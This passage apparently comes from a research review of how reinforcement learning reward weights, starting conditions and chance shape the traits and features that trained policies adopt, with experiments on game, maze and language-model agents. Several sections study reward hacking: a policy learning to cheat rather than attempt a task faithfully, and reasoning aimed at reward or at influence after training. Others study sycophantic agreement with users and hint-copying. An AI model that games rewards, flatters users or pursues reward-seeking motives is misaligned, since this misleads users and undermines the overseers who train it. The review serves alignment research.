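Over many steps the effect can become large. Suppose half of a policy's answers agree with the user. Agreeing answers score 0.08 higher on correctness and 0.2 lower on brevity, and brevity has weight $w$. Agreement is then worth $0.08 - 0.2w$ in total reward, which is positive below $w = 0.4$ and negative above it. A policy trained at $w = 0.35$ gains 0.01 from agreeing, and one trained at $w = 0.45$ loses 0.01. If these differences stay constant and all agreeing answers earn the same reward, as do all the others, each step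 adds $\eta$ times the difference to the log-odds of agreeing, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. With $\eta = 1$ the two policies separate like this:

| Training steps | Share agreeing, w = 0.35 | Share agreeing, w = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 49.8% |
| 100 | 73% | 27% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

After $n$ steps, the idealised update has multiplied the starting probabilities by $\exp(\eta n R)$. This gives the optimal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta = 1/(\eta n)$. A longer run therefore makes the final policy more sensitive to the reward weights, just as a smaller KL coefficient does.

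In practice the covariances change as the policy does. They become zero when a trait stops varying, so training cannot select for or against agreement once a policy always agrees with the user.

### Tests of the equation

Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation on a policy small enough for exact calculation, a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. Each answer had a hidden quality that set its chance of earning a reward, and a yes-or-no trait that was not part of the reward. The researchers made the trait more or less common among high-quality answers. Averaged over five seeds, the policy produced the trait more often when it was positively correlated with quality and less often when it was negatively correlated, although the reward stayed the same.

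Their next experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open language model from Alibaba. The model answered arithmetic questions with four answer options, and the prompts included a hint such as "My guess is B." A correct answer earned 1 and anything else earned 0, whether or not the answer matched the hint. The researchers made the hints correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and left them out in a sixth condition. In each condition, they trained the model with three random seeds, for 100 updates of 16 new questions each.

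To measure how much a policy relied on the hint, the experiment used 512 test questions, each in two versions that differed only in which wrong option the hint named. The score is how much more often the policy picked a particular wrong option when the hint named it than when the hint named the other one. It is 0 for a policy that ignores hints and 1 for a policy that always copies them. This score measures feature reliance directly, although the feature is part of the input and not inside the network.

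At 50% accuracy, one of the three seeds came to follow almost every wrong hint. Two of three did so at 75%, and two of three at 90%. The measure stayed near zero in the 10%, 25% and no-hint conditions. After averaging over seeds, the sum of the covariances over training was within 0.016 of the measured change in every condition.

An analysis of optimal policies would not have predicted this. The best policy works out every sum, however accurate the hints are, and the model could learn to do so, since the no-hint runs ended at 99% accuracy. But copying a hint that is right half the time gives an untrained model twice the reward of guessing among four options, so copying can spread before the model has learned the arithmetic.

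The hint accuracy is a property of the training data, not a reward weight, but it changes the same covariance that a weight would. The effect of moderate changes is hard to separate from chance. Moving from 50% to 75% raised the number of copying runs from one in three to two in three, which could easily be luck. The contrast between the extremes is better supported. All five copying runs were among the nine with hints at least 50% accurate, and if they had fallen at random among the 18 runs, this would have happened only about 1.5% of the time. (That figure is somewhat too favourable, because it groups the conditions after the fact and runs with the same seed shared their questions.)

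To study internal features, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on school mathematics problems, again rewarding only correct answers. They tracked 15 of the 32,768 SAE features at one layer in the middle of the network. Before training, five had the highest correlations with correctness (around 0.26), five had the most negative (around −0.38), and five had almost none. Over 20 training steps and three runs, the positively correlated features generally became more active and the negatively correlated ones less active. Most of this change happened in the first three to five steps, but accuracy kept improving afterwards. The changes calculated from the equation correlated at 0.98 with the directly measured changes.

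That correlation shows only that sampled answers are enough to estimate the covariance accurately, because the equation is an identity and holds for any training run. Calculating $\omega$ also requires the policy that comes out of the step, so Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for changes, not to forecast them. The closest thing to a forecast in this experiment is each feature's correlation with reward before training, which usually indicated which way the feature would move.

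The researchers also trained only the layers after the one they measured. A given text therefore produced the same activity at the measured layer at every checkpoint, which made the transmission term zero by construction. Although the researchers measured the model's internal activity and repeated the training, they found only that the model wrote more texts of the kinds that activate certain features. This does not establish whether the model also came to use those features differently. Neither language-model experiment varied a reward weight.

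If a harmful trait hitchhikes, Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting $\lambda s$ from the reward. In the idealised update, this changes the selection term to $\eta[\mathrm{Cov}(R,s) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(s)]$, so the trait stops rising once $\lambda$ reaches $\mathrm{Cov}(R,s)/\mathrm{Var}(s)$. For the policy above that gains 0.01 from agreeing, that value is 0.01. But the right $\lambda$ depends on all the other weights and on the current policy, so it is another number to tune.

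The covariance with $\omega$ gives the total selection on a trait, but it does not show how much each training pressure contributes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The paper tests the framework on several training pipelines and models, and aims to replace qualitative arguments about why traits spread and help developers intervene on the cause. Developers also need this breakdown to predict the effect of changing one weight. The total could be zero because two strong pressures cancel, and a small change in either weight would then bring the trait back.

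### When every answer is correct

GRPO standardises the rewards within each group of answers, which changes how a reward weight affects a trait. Suppose a policy writes four correct answers that exceed a target length by 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens. Each correct answer receives a reward of 1, minus a penalty for each token over the target. The standardised reward, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each answer.

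| Tokens over target | Reward, penalty 0.0003 | Reward, penalty 0.00003 | Advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.997 | +1.34 |
| 200 | 0.94 | 0.994 | +0.45 |
| 300 | 0.91 | 0.991 | −0.45 |
| 400 | 0.88 | 0.988 | −1.34 |

With the larger penalty, the mean is 0.925 and the standard deviation is 0.0335. With the smaller one, the deviations from the mean and the standard deviation are both a tenth as large, so the advantages are the same. (Some software divides by three instead of four when it computes the standard deviation of four answers. The advantages are then ±1.16 and ±0.39, again for both penalties.) Software usually adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Soubki and colleagues used $10^{-8}$, so the penalty would have to fall to about $10^{-10}$ per token before the constant made much difference.

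Suppose the two longest answers are long because they check their arithmetic. The covariance between the advantage and checking is −0.45 with either penalty, so training discourages checking equally in both cases. With no penalty, all four advantages are zero and this group has no effect on checking. When the main reward is tied, changing the size of a small nonzero term hardly changes its effect.

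The size of the penalty matters again once one answer is wrong. If the longest answer is wrong and the other three are correct, the wrong one has an advantage of about −1.73 under both penalties. The advantages of the best and worst correct answers differ by 0.13 under the larger penalty and by 0.014 under the smaller.

All-correct groups become more common as the policy improves during training. With eight answers per group, a policy that is right half the time on a prompt produces an all-correct group 0.4% of the time. At 90% accuracy this rises to 43%, and at 99% to 92%. A small penalty may therefore have little influence while the policy is learning a task and much more once it has learned it, even if the penalty's weight stays the same. Methods that only subtract the mean preserve the tenfold difference between the penalties. Some newer methods normalise each reward component separately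 before adding them.

### Starting conditions and chance

In the idealised update, two equally rewarded answers keep their relative probabilities. Ordinary gradient training does not have this property, as the AI safety group Geodesic illustrates in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*. The policy in these models chooses among three actions and gives action $i$ a probability $\pi_i$ proportional to $\exp(\theta_i)$. A training step changes each $\theta_i$ on average by

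$$\Delta\theta_i = \eta\,\pi_i\,(R_i - \bar R)$$

The factor $\pi_i$ appears because training can reinforce an action only when the policy tries it. If two actions earn the same reward, the more common one gets the larger increase, which makes it even more common. Geodesic calls this a rich-get-richer effect and proves that the ratio between the two actions' probabilities keeps growing as long as some worse action is available.

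Suppose three actions have rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and starting probabilities of 30%, 20% and 50%. With very small steps, the two good actions have probabilities of about 82% and 17% by the time the bad one has fallen to 1%. Their ratio has grown from 1.5 to 4.8, whereas it would still be 1.5 under the optimal policy for a KL-penalized reward.

A head start can also outweigh a difference in reward. If the second action earned 1.1 instead of 1, the first would still gain on it at the start of training, and the second would need about 1.23 to prevent this. Given enough steps, training in this model always reaches the action with the highest reward, but a real run may stop long before that. So a bonus that switches the optimal policy may not switch the policy that training produces.

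Chance can also give one action a head start. When Geodesic simulated training with a limited number of sampled actions per step, policies that started with the two good actions equally probable came to favour different ones, depending on which they sampled early. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced this variation. This is a simple model of the seed baseline, and it implies that the baseline depends on training settings as well as the reward.

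In another of Geodesic's examples, a policy can attempt a task faithfully, which succeeds 80% of the time, or cheat, which always earns the reward. If the two are equally common at the start, training leads to cheating. If cheating starts out rare enough, the policy learns the faithful method first and moves to cheating only under prolonged training. With small samples, the policy sometimes moves to cheating early even from these starting points.

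Geodesic also applies the model to internal reasoning, treating the policy as a mixture of three patterns of thought. One usually fails the task, one succeeds for the intended reasons, and one succeeds equally often in training but fails in new situations. Training raises the combined share of the two successful patterns, and whichever was more common at the start comes to dominate. Runs with different starting mixtures look identical throughout training and begin to behave differently only when the situation changes.

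If two patterns of thought produce the same outputs in training, every reward component that scores outputs gives them the same score, so no choice of weights can favour one over the other. The weights could still affect how quickly both displace the unsuccessful pattern, but the choice between the two would depend on the starting model and chance.

Geodesic stresses that these models are illustrations and do not prove that language models behave the same way. It cites an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues, who observed similar learning, though in starting models they had built for the purpose out of several conditional policies. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also find that reward alone does not determine what an agent learns. They compared over 100 sequences of training tasks by measuring agents' behaviour in more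 than 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features drive how agents generalise.

Training that rewards correctness can even make a policy use a correct method less. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives this for training with verifiable rewards. When a correct method is hard and specific to one field, easier methods such as brute computation can do better overall. The correct method can then fall below the threshold at which training reinforces it, and the policy gradually abandons it.

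### Selection of motives

The behavioural selection model extends the argument from answers to the computations that produce them. It treats a policy's choices as the combined effect of many cognitive patterns, each of which makes certain actions more likely in certain contexts. A pattern gains influence if the actions it promotes earn reward. Its final influence also depends on how common it was before training and on whether a network can represent it simply and run it quickly.

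If a coding agent's reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score, agents with different motivations could earn the maximum. One might seek reward for its own sake, another might seek it as a means to influence after training, and a third might have several narrower aims, such as passing tests and writing code that the reward model scores highly. Training on this reward does not distinguish among them.

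A patchwork agent and an agent that aims at reward should respond differently to a change of weight. If the developer doubles the weight on the reward model's score, the patchwork agent has to give more influence to one of its aims and less to another. The agent that aims at reward can keep the same aim and change only its behaviour, provided it can work out what the new reward favours. The model therefore implies that the internal effect of a weight depends on what kind of policy has already emerged, but this is an inference rather than an experimental result.

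*Physics of RL* turns part of the model into equations. It divides a policy's attempts at a task into those that include reasoning about reward and those that do not, and gives each kind its own success rate. If $q$ is the share of reward-seeking attempts and $d$ is their advantage in average reward, the standard equation for competition of this kind is

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = q(1-q)\,d$$

The right side is the covariance between reward and a yes-or-no trait, which is the selection term of the Price equation again. The toy model adds learning. Each approach improves with use, and improvements can transfer between environments. In a single environment, reward-seeking wins if it starts out more successful and the direct approach does not catch up quickly, or if both start equally successful but reward-seeking improves much faster.

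Reward-seeking can win from a lower starting share when there are many environments, provided that it helps on average and transfers at least as well as task-specific skills. In the simulations, the number of environments needed rises as the starting share falls, roughly along a straight line on logarithmic axes. The post warns that "we shouldn't take this particular toy model too seriously". One of the model's simplifications is that getting better at a task in one mode does not help in the other.

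A length penalty could reverse the result. If reasoning about reward raises success from 90% to 92% but takes 200 extra tokens, a penalty of 0.0001 per token cancels the advantage, and a larger one makes training suppress the reasoning instead of favouring it. It is uncertain how often ordinary training produces such reasoning. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) could not replicate in Olmo 3 an effect that Apollo Research and OpenAI had reported.

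Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, restates the framework in terms of motivations. Rewarding a behaviour strengthens the motivation behind it and weakens others available in the same context, and the change carries over to other tasks in proportion to their similarity. A developer who tunes a reward weight on one task could therefore affect motivations on another, where nobody is measuring them.

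### Predictions for one change of weight

These models make different predictions in the following case. Suppose a policy can answer a question by working it out or by copying a hint. Copying saves 200 tokens but lowers accuracy by three percentage points. Doubling the length penalty from 0.0001 to 0.0002 per token changes the net effect of copying on expected reward from −0.01 to +0.01.

In the idealised update, copying slowly declines at the old penalty and slowly spreads at the new one. All runs at a given penalty move in the same direction, and the gap between the two penalties widens with each step. Under GRPO, the effect of doubling the penalty depends on the prompts. It matters only in groups that contain both correct and wrong answers. In groups where every answer is correct, copying already had the advantage at the old penalty and gains nothing from the new one.

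The starting policy matters more in Geodesic's models. If it almost never copies, the new penalty may have little effect in a run of ordinary length. If it copies about half the time, chance in the first few steps can send two runs with the same penalty in opposite directions, and the penalty only changes how likely each direction is. Under the behavioural selection model, copying could come from trust in the user, a habit of saving effort or an attempt to please the grader. The penalty favours all three equally as long as they lead to the same answers, so two policies could copy equally often for different reasons and diverge later, when the hints become unreliable.

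The hint experiment of Soubki and colleagues fits the models that include chance better than the idealised update, which would produce a smooth shift common to all seeds. At 75% accuracy, two runs ended up copying nearly every wrong hint and the third did not, although all three had the same reward. The Price equation is compatible with both a common shift and diverging runs, because it holds for each run separately.

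## Experiments on game-playing and maze agents trained with different rewards

Game-playing agents take less compute to train than language models, so researchers can train dozens of them on one reward and see how much they differ by chance. Some researchers have changed the reward, or the levels in which agents earn it, and a few have also examined the networks' internals.

### A second ball in Pong

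In the video game Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Selder, Fleig and colleagues (2025) trained agents on three versions of the game. In the first, the agent received a reward of 1 for getting the ball past its opponent and −1 for missing it. The second version added another ball that had no effect on the reward. In the third, the agent also received 1 for hitting the second ball and −1 for missing it. Both balls started in the middle and flew towards the same side at opposite angles, so the agent had to choose which to go for first.

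The researchers measured feature reliance with a saliency method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the network's output and works backwards, dividing each neuron's score among the neurons that feed into it according to how much each contributed. They first scored the 512 neurons in the last hidden layer and kept the smallest set that made up 90% of the total. For each of these neurons they continued back to the pixels, then added up the scores of the pixels belonging to each object. The attention to an object $o$ is

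$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{k\in S} R_k(x)\sum_{p\in P_o} R_p^{(k)}(x)$$

Here $X$ is a set of 50 game images, $S$ is the set of neurons kept, and $P_o$ is the set of pixels that show the object. $R_k(x)$ is the score of neuron $k$ for the output, and $R_p^{(k)}(x)$ is the score of pixel $p$ for that neuron. Each agent's attention profile has one number for each ball, paddle and displayed score.

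When the second ball carried no reward, agents attended mostly to the first. When it did carry a reward, they attended more to the second. To compare this difference with chance variation, the researchers trained 50 agents on each of these two versions and used a statistic called analysis of similarities (ANOSIM). It takes the distance between the profiles of every pair of agents and ranks all the distances from smallest to largest. The statistic is

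$$R = \frac{\bar r_B - \bar r_W}{M/2}$$

where $\bar r_B$ is the average rank of pairs from different groups, $\bar r_W$ is the average rank of pairs from the same group, and $M$ is the number of pairs. With two agents in each group there are six distances, two of them within groups. If those two are the smallest, the average ranks are 4.5 and 1.5, so $R = 1$. If they rank first and fourth, the averages are 4 and 2.5, so $R = 0.5$. When the grouping makes no difference, $R$ is about 0.

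The Pong agents gave $R = 0.97$ across 4,950 pairs, so the two rewards separated the profiles almost completely. The pairs within each version serve as the seed baseline. The reported p-value of 0.01 is the lowest possible here because the test used only 99 random shufflings of the group labels. $R$ shows that the profiles differed reliably, but it depends only on ranks, so a small but very consistent difference would give the same value as a large one.

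The difference also showed in behaviour. The researchers tested 20 trained agents from each version in 100 trials in which an agent could reach either ball but not both. Agents most often went for the ball they attended to most. Swapping the colours of the balls and retraining left the pattern unchanged, so the agents were not simply drawn to the brighter or darker ball.

Agents also kept attending to the unrewarded ball at the end of training, and sometimes went for it in the choice trials, though no part of the reward favoured this. The two balls look alike, and early in training the agents attended to them almost equally. The difference grew only later. Some of the early attention to the unrewarded ball may have persisted because it barely reduced the agents' reward.

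This study changed the reward, looked inside the network and repeated the training many times, but it switched a reward component on or off rather than adjusting its weight. The second ball's reward went from zero to the same as the first ball's, so a developer cannot infer from the result what would happen if that reward rose from 1 to 1.1. The second ball also bounced off the opponent's paddle when it was unrewarded but passed through it when it was rewarded, and this difference in movement could account for some of the separation.

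### Changing the algorithm and keeping the reward

In a second experiment, Selder and colleagues varied the training algorithm instead of the reward. They trained ten agents for each combination of four standard algorithms and four Atari games. Two of the algorithms, A2C and PPO, adjust the policy's action probabilities directly. The other two, DQN and QR-DQN, learn to estimate the value of each action and choose the action with the highest estimate. The networks were identical apart from the output layer.

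The algorithm alone separated the attention profiles, with $R$ at 0.80 in Pong, 0.88 in Space Invaders, 0.90 in Breakout and 0.93 in Ms. Pacman. The profiles differed even where the algorithms reached similar scores. A2C, PPO and QR-DQN all scored about 400 in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The bricks took up about 60% of attention in QR-DQN agents, but only about 20% in A2C and PPO agents.

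Recolouring the bricks made the DQN and QR-DQN agents lose nearly all their score, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the displayed score and a wall, which none of the agents attended to much, made no measurable difference to any of them. So agents with the same reward and similar scores can fail in different situations.

These values of $R$ do not show whether the algorithm or the reward has the larger effect, because they come from different games and measure only consistency. "Algorithm" here includes its usual settings, such as the discount factor, which was 0.98 for the PPO agents and 0.99 for the others. Still, a developer who keeps the reward weights fixed and changes the training method should not assume that feature reliance will stay the same.

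### Can saliency maps be trusted?

All of this evidence depends on saliency maps, which have a poor record as explanations of game-playing agents. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents based on such maps. Only three (7%) came with further experimental evidence.

They then tested some claims of this kind. A well-known one is that Breakout agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the bricks, and a saliency map of their agent did highlight the area around a tunnel. But when they shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel's saliency changed with its position on the screen, falling in some places and rising in others.

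Another test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. The researchers froze the score, randomised it, reset it from time to time or made it count down. These interventions changed how much reward the agent earned but hardly changed the saliency of the score. The correlations between changes in saliency and changes in reward were only 0.04 to 0.27. Two agents could therefore have similar saliency maps and behave differently. Atrey and colleagues recommend testing any hypothesis drawn from a saliency map by changing the game itself.

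*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) recounts related problems with image classifiers, where some saliency methods are insensitive to the network's parameters and several did little better than random when researchers removed the pixels they ranked highest and retrained the network. But insensitivity to parameters would hide differences between policies, so it can't explain why the Pong profiles separated so cleanly. In *Interpretability in Action* (2024), a study of a Minecraft agent called VPT, two gradient-based methods passed the standard tests, which randomise the network's parameters or its training data and check that the maps change.

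Selder and colleagues answer the criticism in two ways. First, they test the agents' behaviour. Recolouring the bricks is the better of their two tests, because the attention profiles suggested which agents would fail and the researchers changed the game to find out. The choice between balls is weaker evidence, because an agent rewarded for hitting the second ball should go for it more often whether or not the saliency map is accurate.

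The second is to repeat the measurements with three other saliency methods: pixel gradients, pixel gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image, and blurring. All of them gave the same preferred ball in each version of Pong and the same heavy reliance on bricks in DQN and QR-DQN agents, but the amounts differed. The three alternatives put more than 60% of the total saliency on the background, and the contrast between the balls was clearest with the original method.

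One smaller effect was less consistent across saliency methods. In another task, agents controlled a simulated arm and pressed the button that matched a colour on a screen. Agents trained with buttons that moved attended more to the buttons than agents trained with fixed ones (p = 0.009, ten agents per group). Gradient maps showed a difference in the same direction, but the statistical test was inconclusive. A small change in a reward weight would presumably have a smaller effect than a new reward component, so the choice of saliency method could matter a lot in an experiment that tested such a change.

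### Agents trained at several values of a weight

Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021) varied a reward weight in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They compared actions and estimated values but did not measure reliance on internal features. Their agent drives in the middle lane of a three-lane road and must merge into the right lane, where another car travels at constant speed. It can slow down and merge behind the car, or speed up and merge in front.

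The reward gave weights of 5, 10, 20 and 50 to four features: distance to the target lane, closeness to the other car, and departures from the initial speed and heading. The agent also earned 1,000 for a successful merge and lost 1,000 for a crash. The researchers varied a fifth weight, on forward progress, from 0 to 4. They trained two agents to near-optimal performance at each value and compared them with a "safe" agent whose weight on progress was 0.

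Even two good agents often choose different actions for reasons that have nothing to do with their priorities, so the researchers counted a disagreement as preference-based only if it met three conditions. Both agents had to be confident in their choices, they had to assign similar values to the current situation, and after up to ten more steps each had to value its own outcome about as highly as the other did. These are the counts from 1,000 episodes:

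| Weight on progress | Disagreements with the safe agent | Of these, preference-based | Disagreements between two agents with the same weight | Of these, preference-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 | 0 | 2,910 | 0 |
| 2 | 2,779 | 182 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 2,464 | 216 | 1,843 | 0 |
| 4 | 2,756 | 927 | 2,000 | 0 |

The raw disagreement counts are almost useless. At a weight of 1, the agent disagreed with its twin, which had the same reward, about twice as often as with the safe agent, which had a different one. The preference-based counts are more informative. Between twins they were zero at every weight, and against the safe agent they were zero at a weight of 1 but not at higher weights. This fits how the agents drove, since at a weight of 1 the agent merged behind the other car, as the safe agent did, and at weights of 2, 3 and 4 it merged in front.

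So the strategy reversed somewhere between a weight of 1 and a weight of 2, much as the theory of optimal policies would predict when one strategy overtakes another. Going from 1 to 2 doubles the weight, but the change was small compared with the other weights. The evidence is thin, because there were only two fully trained agents at each value and the filter depends on three hand-picked thresholds. The agents had only ten inputs, such as the position and speed of each car, so measuring their reliance on each input would have been fairly easy. Without that measurement, we can't rule out that the faster agents used the same inputs as the safe one and traded them off differently.

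Other misweighted rewards have done less damage than one might expect. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for simulated tasks and checked whether larger networks trained on them did worse by the true reward. Four of the nine had the right components with the wrong weights. One gave too little weight to health in an epidemic, one gave too little to smooth movement in an Atari game, and two were for controlling traffic. Of the four, only the traffic reward that penalised lane changes too lightly led larger networks to do worse by the true reward. Four of the other five rewards, which measured the wrong thing or took measurements in the wrong places, had the same effect.

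With the lane-change reward, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network reached a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. A weight that seems harmless in a small network may therefore be harmful in a larger one. In the Atari game, the true reward at first rose along with the misweighted reward, then fell as training continued. Pan and colleagues varied the size of the network, the length of training and the precision of the agent's actions and observations, but they kept each wrong weight fixed and looked only at behaviour.

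### A few changed levels

The levels an agent trains on can matter as much as its reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the trained agents usually ran past it to the end of the level.

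The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Changing just 2% of the levels made agents much more likely to pursue the coin in tests, and changing more levels increased this further. In the other 98%, running to the coin and running to the right earn the same reward, so the changed levels probably break the tie, as a tiny penalty does when every answer is correct.

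A small change in training does not always change the goal an agent learns. In a maze game where the agent looks for cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region. Agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always there. In another maze, agents had learned to find a yellow line. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, they went for the gem 89% of the time. The reward had never distinguished colour from shape, so this preference must have come from the network and the way it learns.

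Langosco and colleagues also compared the part of an agent that chooses actions with its "critic", which PPO trains to estimate future reward. In CoinRun, the critic's estimate was highest near the wall at the end of the level, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the spot the critic rated most highly. The same reward had taught the critic to give high estimates at the wall and the action-choosing part to move right.

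Later studies repeated and refined the CoinRun result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the training levels were enough for agents to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) took an agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin elsewhere. The agent collected the coin in 59.1% of them, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. This small advantage may only reflect better skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Scores alone can therefore make an agent seem to pursue a goal it mostly ignores.

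### Goals from earlier training

The agents in these experiments had only one training stage. Brown and Young studied what happens when the reward changes partway through training. Their agents explored small mazes and earned a reward of 1 for reaching an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross. They trained 12 agents on one goal each, then trained copies of each on eight second goals, for a total of 108 agents including the original 12. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

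The agents' choices were orderly enough that a single score for each object, fitted to three quarters of the pairs, predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs with a clear preference. Shape generally influenced these scores more than colour. Features of the first goal kept their value after training on a second goal without them, so an agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still tended to pursue blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained value, and the second goal's new feature gained less than it otherwise would have. In these cases, reversing the order of the goals could change the final preferences considerably.

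To explain this, Brown and Young describe each agent by ten numbers, $w$, instead of its 4.8 million network parameters. An object with features $\phi$ has the value $v = \phi\cdot Sw$, where $S$ is a matrix that is the same for all agents. An agent alone with the object reaches it with probability $\Pi = e^v/(1+e^v)$. Training changes $w$ so as to increase

$$J = \Pi + \tau\,H(\Pi)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of reaching the object or not, and $\tau$ represents how imperfectly agents pursue their goals. They call the method latent policy gradients. The gradient of $J$ is

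$$\nabla_w J = (1-\tau v)\,\Pi(1-\Pi)\,S^{T}\phi$$

so $w$ always moves along the direction $S^T\phi$ and stops when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$. If the goal $\phi_g$ has the value $v_g$ before training, the value of any other object $\phi'$ changes by

$$\Delta v' = \left(\frac{1}{\tau}-v_g\right)\frac{\phi'\cdot SS^T\phi_g}{\phi_g\cdot SS^T\phi_g}$$

The matrix $SS^T$ measures how similar the features are for this kind of network, and its diagonal shows how strongly each one drives learning. After fitting, the entry for the cross shape was 8.9, compared with 4.5 for red and 1.6 for black, the colour of the maze walls. The fitted $\tau$ was 0.698, so training on a goal raises its value to 1.43. If all values start at zero and each stage runs to completion, the fitted numbers give these feature values:

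| Feature | Red cross only | Red diamond only | Red cross, then red diamond | Red diamond, then red cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.47 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| Cross | 0.97 | −0.20 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Diamond | −0.05 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The cross keeps most of its value after the agent trains on the diamond. If the agent trains on the diamond first, it already values red, so training has to add less value to the red cross, and the cross's shape gains only 0.56 instead of 0.97. The second goal ends up with the same total value in both orders, 1.43, but the split between colour and shape differs.

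Brown and Young fitted the model's 57 shared parameters to 298 agents, including some trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. The fitted model predicted the preferred object in 88% of pairs with a clear preference. A version fitted only to agents trained in one stage also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages much better than chance. Most of the benefit of including earlier stages came from knowing which goals an agent had ever trained on, and their order mattered little overall. The average prediction error was 0.204 for a variant that considered only the last stage, 0.153 for one that ignored order, and 0.151 for the full model.

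The study measured the agents' behaviour, not the networks' internals, so the ten numbers summarise preferences and may not correspond to anything the network computes. It also trained each agent with only one seed, so a difference between any two agents could be due to chance, although the patterns do appear in averages over many agents.

These experiments did not test the model's prediction about reward weights. If a developer multiplies the reward for reaching the goal by 1.1, the goal's final value in the model also rises by 10%, from 1.43 to 1.58. If all values started at zero, red and cross both rise by 10% and keep the same ratio, because that ratio depends on $S$, not on the size of the reward. If earlier training had already given red some value, the additional value goes mostly to the cross, which drives learning more strongly, and the ratio shifts slightly. The effect of a small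 change in a weight would then depend on what the agent had learned before.

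## Experiments that change reward coefficients in language models

Training is expensive, so researchers who change a language model's reward usually train one model per setting and compare test scores. In one such experiment, a slight change to the reward changed the scores a lot, while in others, halving or doubling a weight barely changed them.

### A slightly altered safety reward

Xu looked for policy jumps in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a large vision-language model, after a round of supervised training. The prompts fell into three classes (safety, human values and general tasks), each with its own reward model. Xu trained three versions. Model-2 differed from Model-1 only in that its safety reward model was slightly modified. Model-3 had the same reward models as Model-1, but Xu removed about 200 training prompts that human annotators had found hard to label as either unsafe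 or normal. Model-2 and Model-3 both scored very differently from Model-1 on safety and human-values tests outside the training data.

Xu does not give the size of the modification, so we can't compare it with, say, a 10% change in a weight. It was probably also a different kind of change. If only one reward model scored each prompt, multiplying all the safety scores by 1.1 would have made no difference, because the algorithm standardised rewards within each group of answers. To have an effect, the modification must have changed the ranking of some answers or the relative gaps between their scores.

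It is also hard to say what change in a reward weight would be equivalent to removing these prompts. Xu suggests that they were borderline safe and may have had conflicting rewards for harmlessness and helpfulness. If so, they could plausibly have much more influence than 200 ordinary prompts on the point at which a model starts refusing.

Chance is a bigger problem, because Xu reports no runs with other seeds. Xu does report that a second software framework gave similar training curves and final performance, which is mildly reassuring, but gives no figures. If ten independent tests were each as noisy as the noisiest Olmo 3 test that Lambert cites, two copies of the same model would differ by at least 3.8 points on at least one test about half the time. Retraining would add further variation.

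Xu measured only test scores and did not examine the model's internals. Model-2 may have come to rely on different features of a request, or it may have used the same features with a different threshold for refusing.

### Sweeps of single weights

*ProSR* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) varied two weights and measured other outcomes as well as accuracy. Its model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, writes out its reasoning before answering questions about the positions of objects in images. The reward combines correctness and format with two penalties, each with a default weight of 0.1. Both penalties use the entropy of the policy's next-token probabilities to measure its uncertainty. One applies when the model gives the same answer for a blank image as for the real one and its uncertainty follows a similar course in both cases. The other applies when uncertainty rises again towards the end of the reasoning.

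To measure these late rises, Li and colleagues divided the reasoning on each of 480 questions into the first 30%, the middle 40% and the last 30%. If $H_M$ and $H_L$ are the average entropies of the middle and last parts, the late-rise rate is

$$\mathrm{LRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[H_L^{(i)} - H_M^{(i)} - m > \tau\big]$$

With $m$ and $\tau$ both at 0.1, this is the share of questions on which entropy was more than 0.2 higher in the last part than in the middle. These are the results for different weights on the late-rise penalty, with the other penalty at its default:

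| Weight on late-rise penalty | Average accuracy | Late-rise rate | Same answer with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.1 | 0.1084 | 0.4375 |
| 0.05 | 68.8 | 0.0186 | 0.3442 |
| 0.10 | 69.3 | 0.0017 | 0.3379 |
| 0.20 | 69.1 | 0.0049 | 0.3406 |

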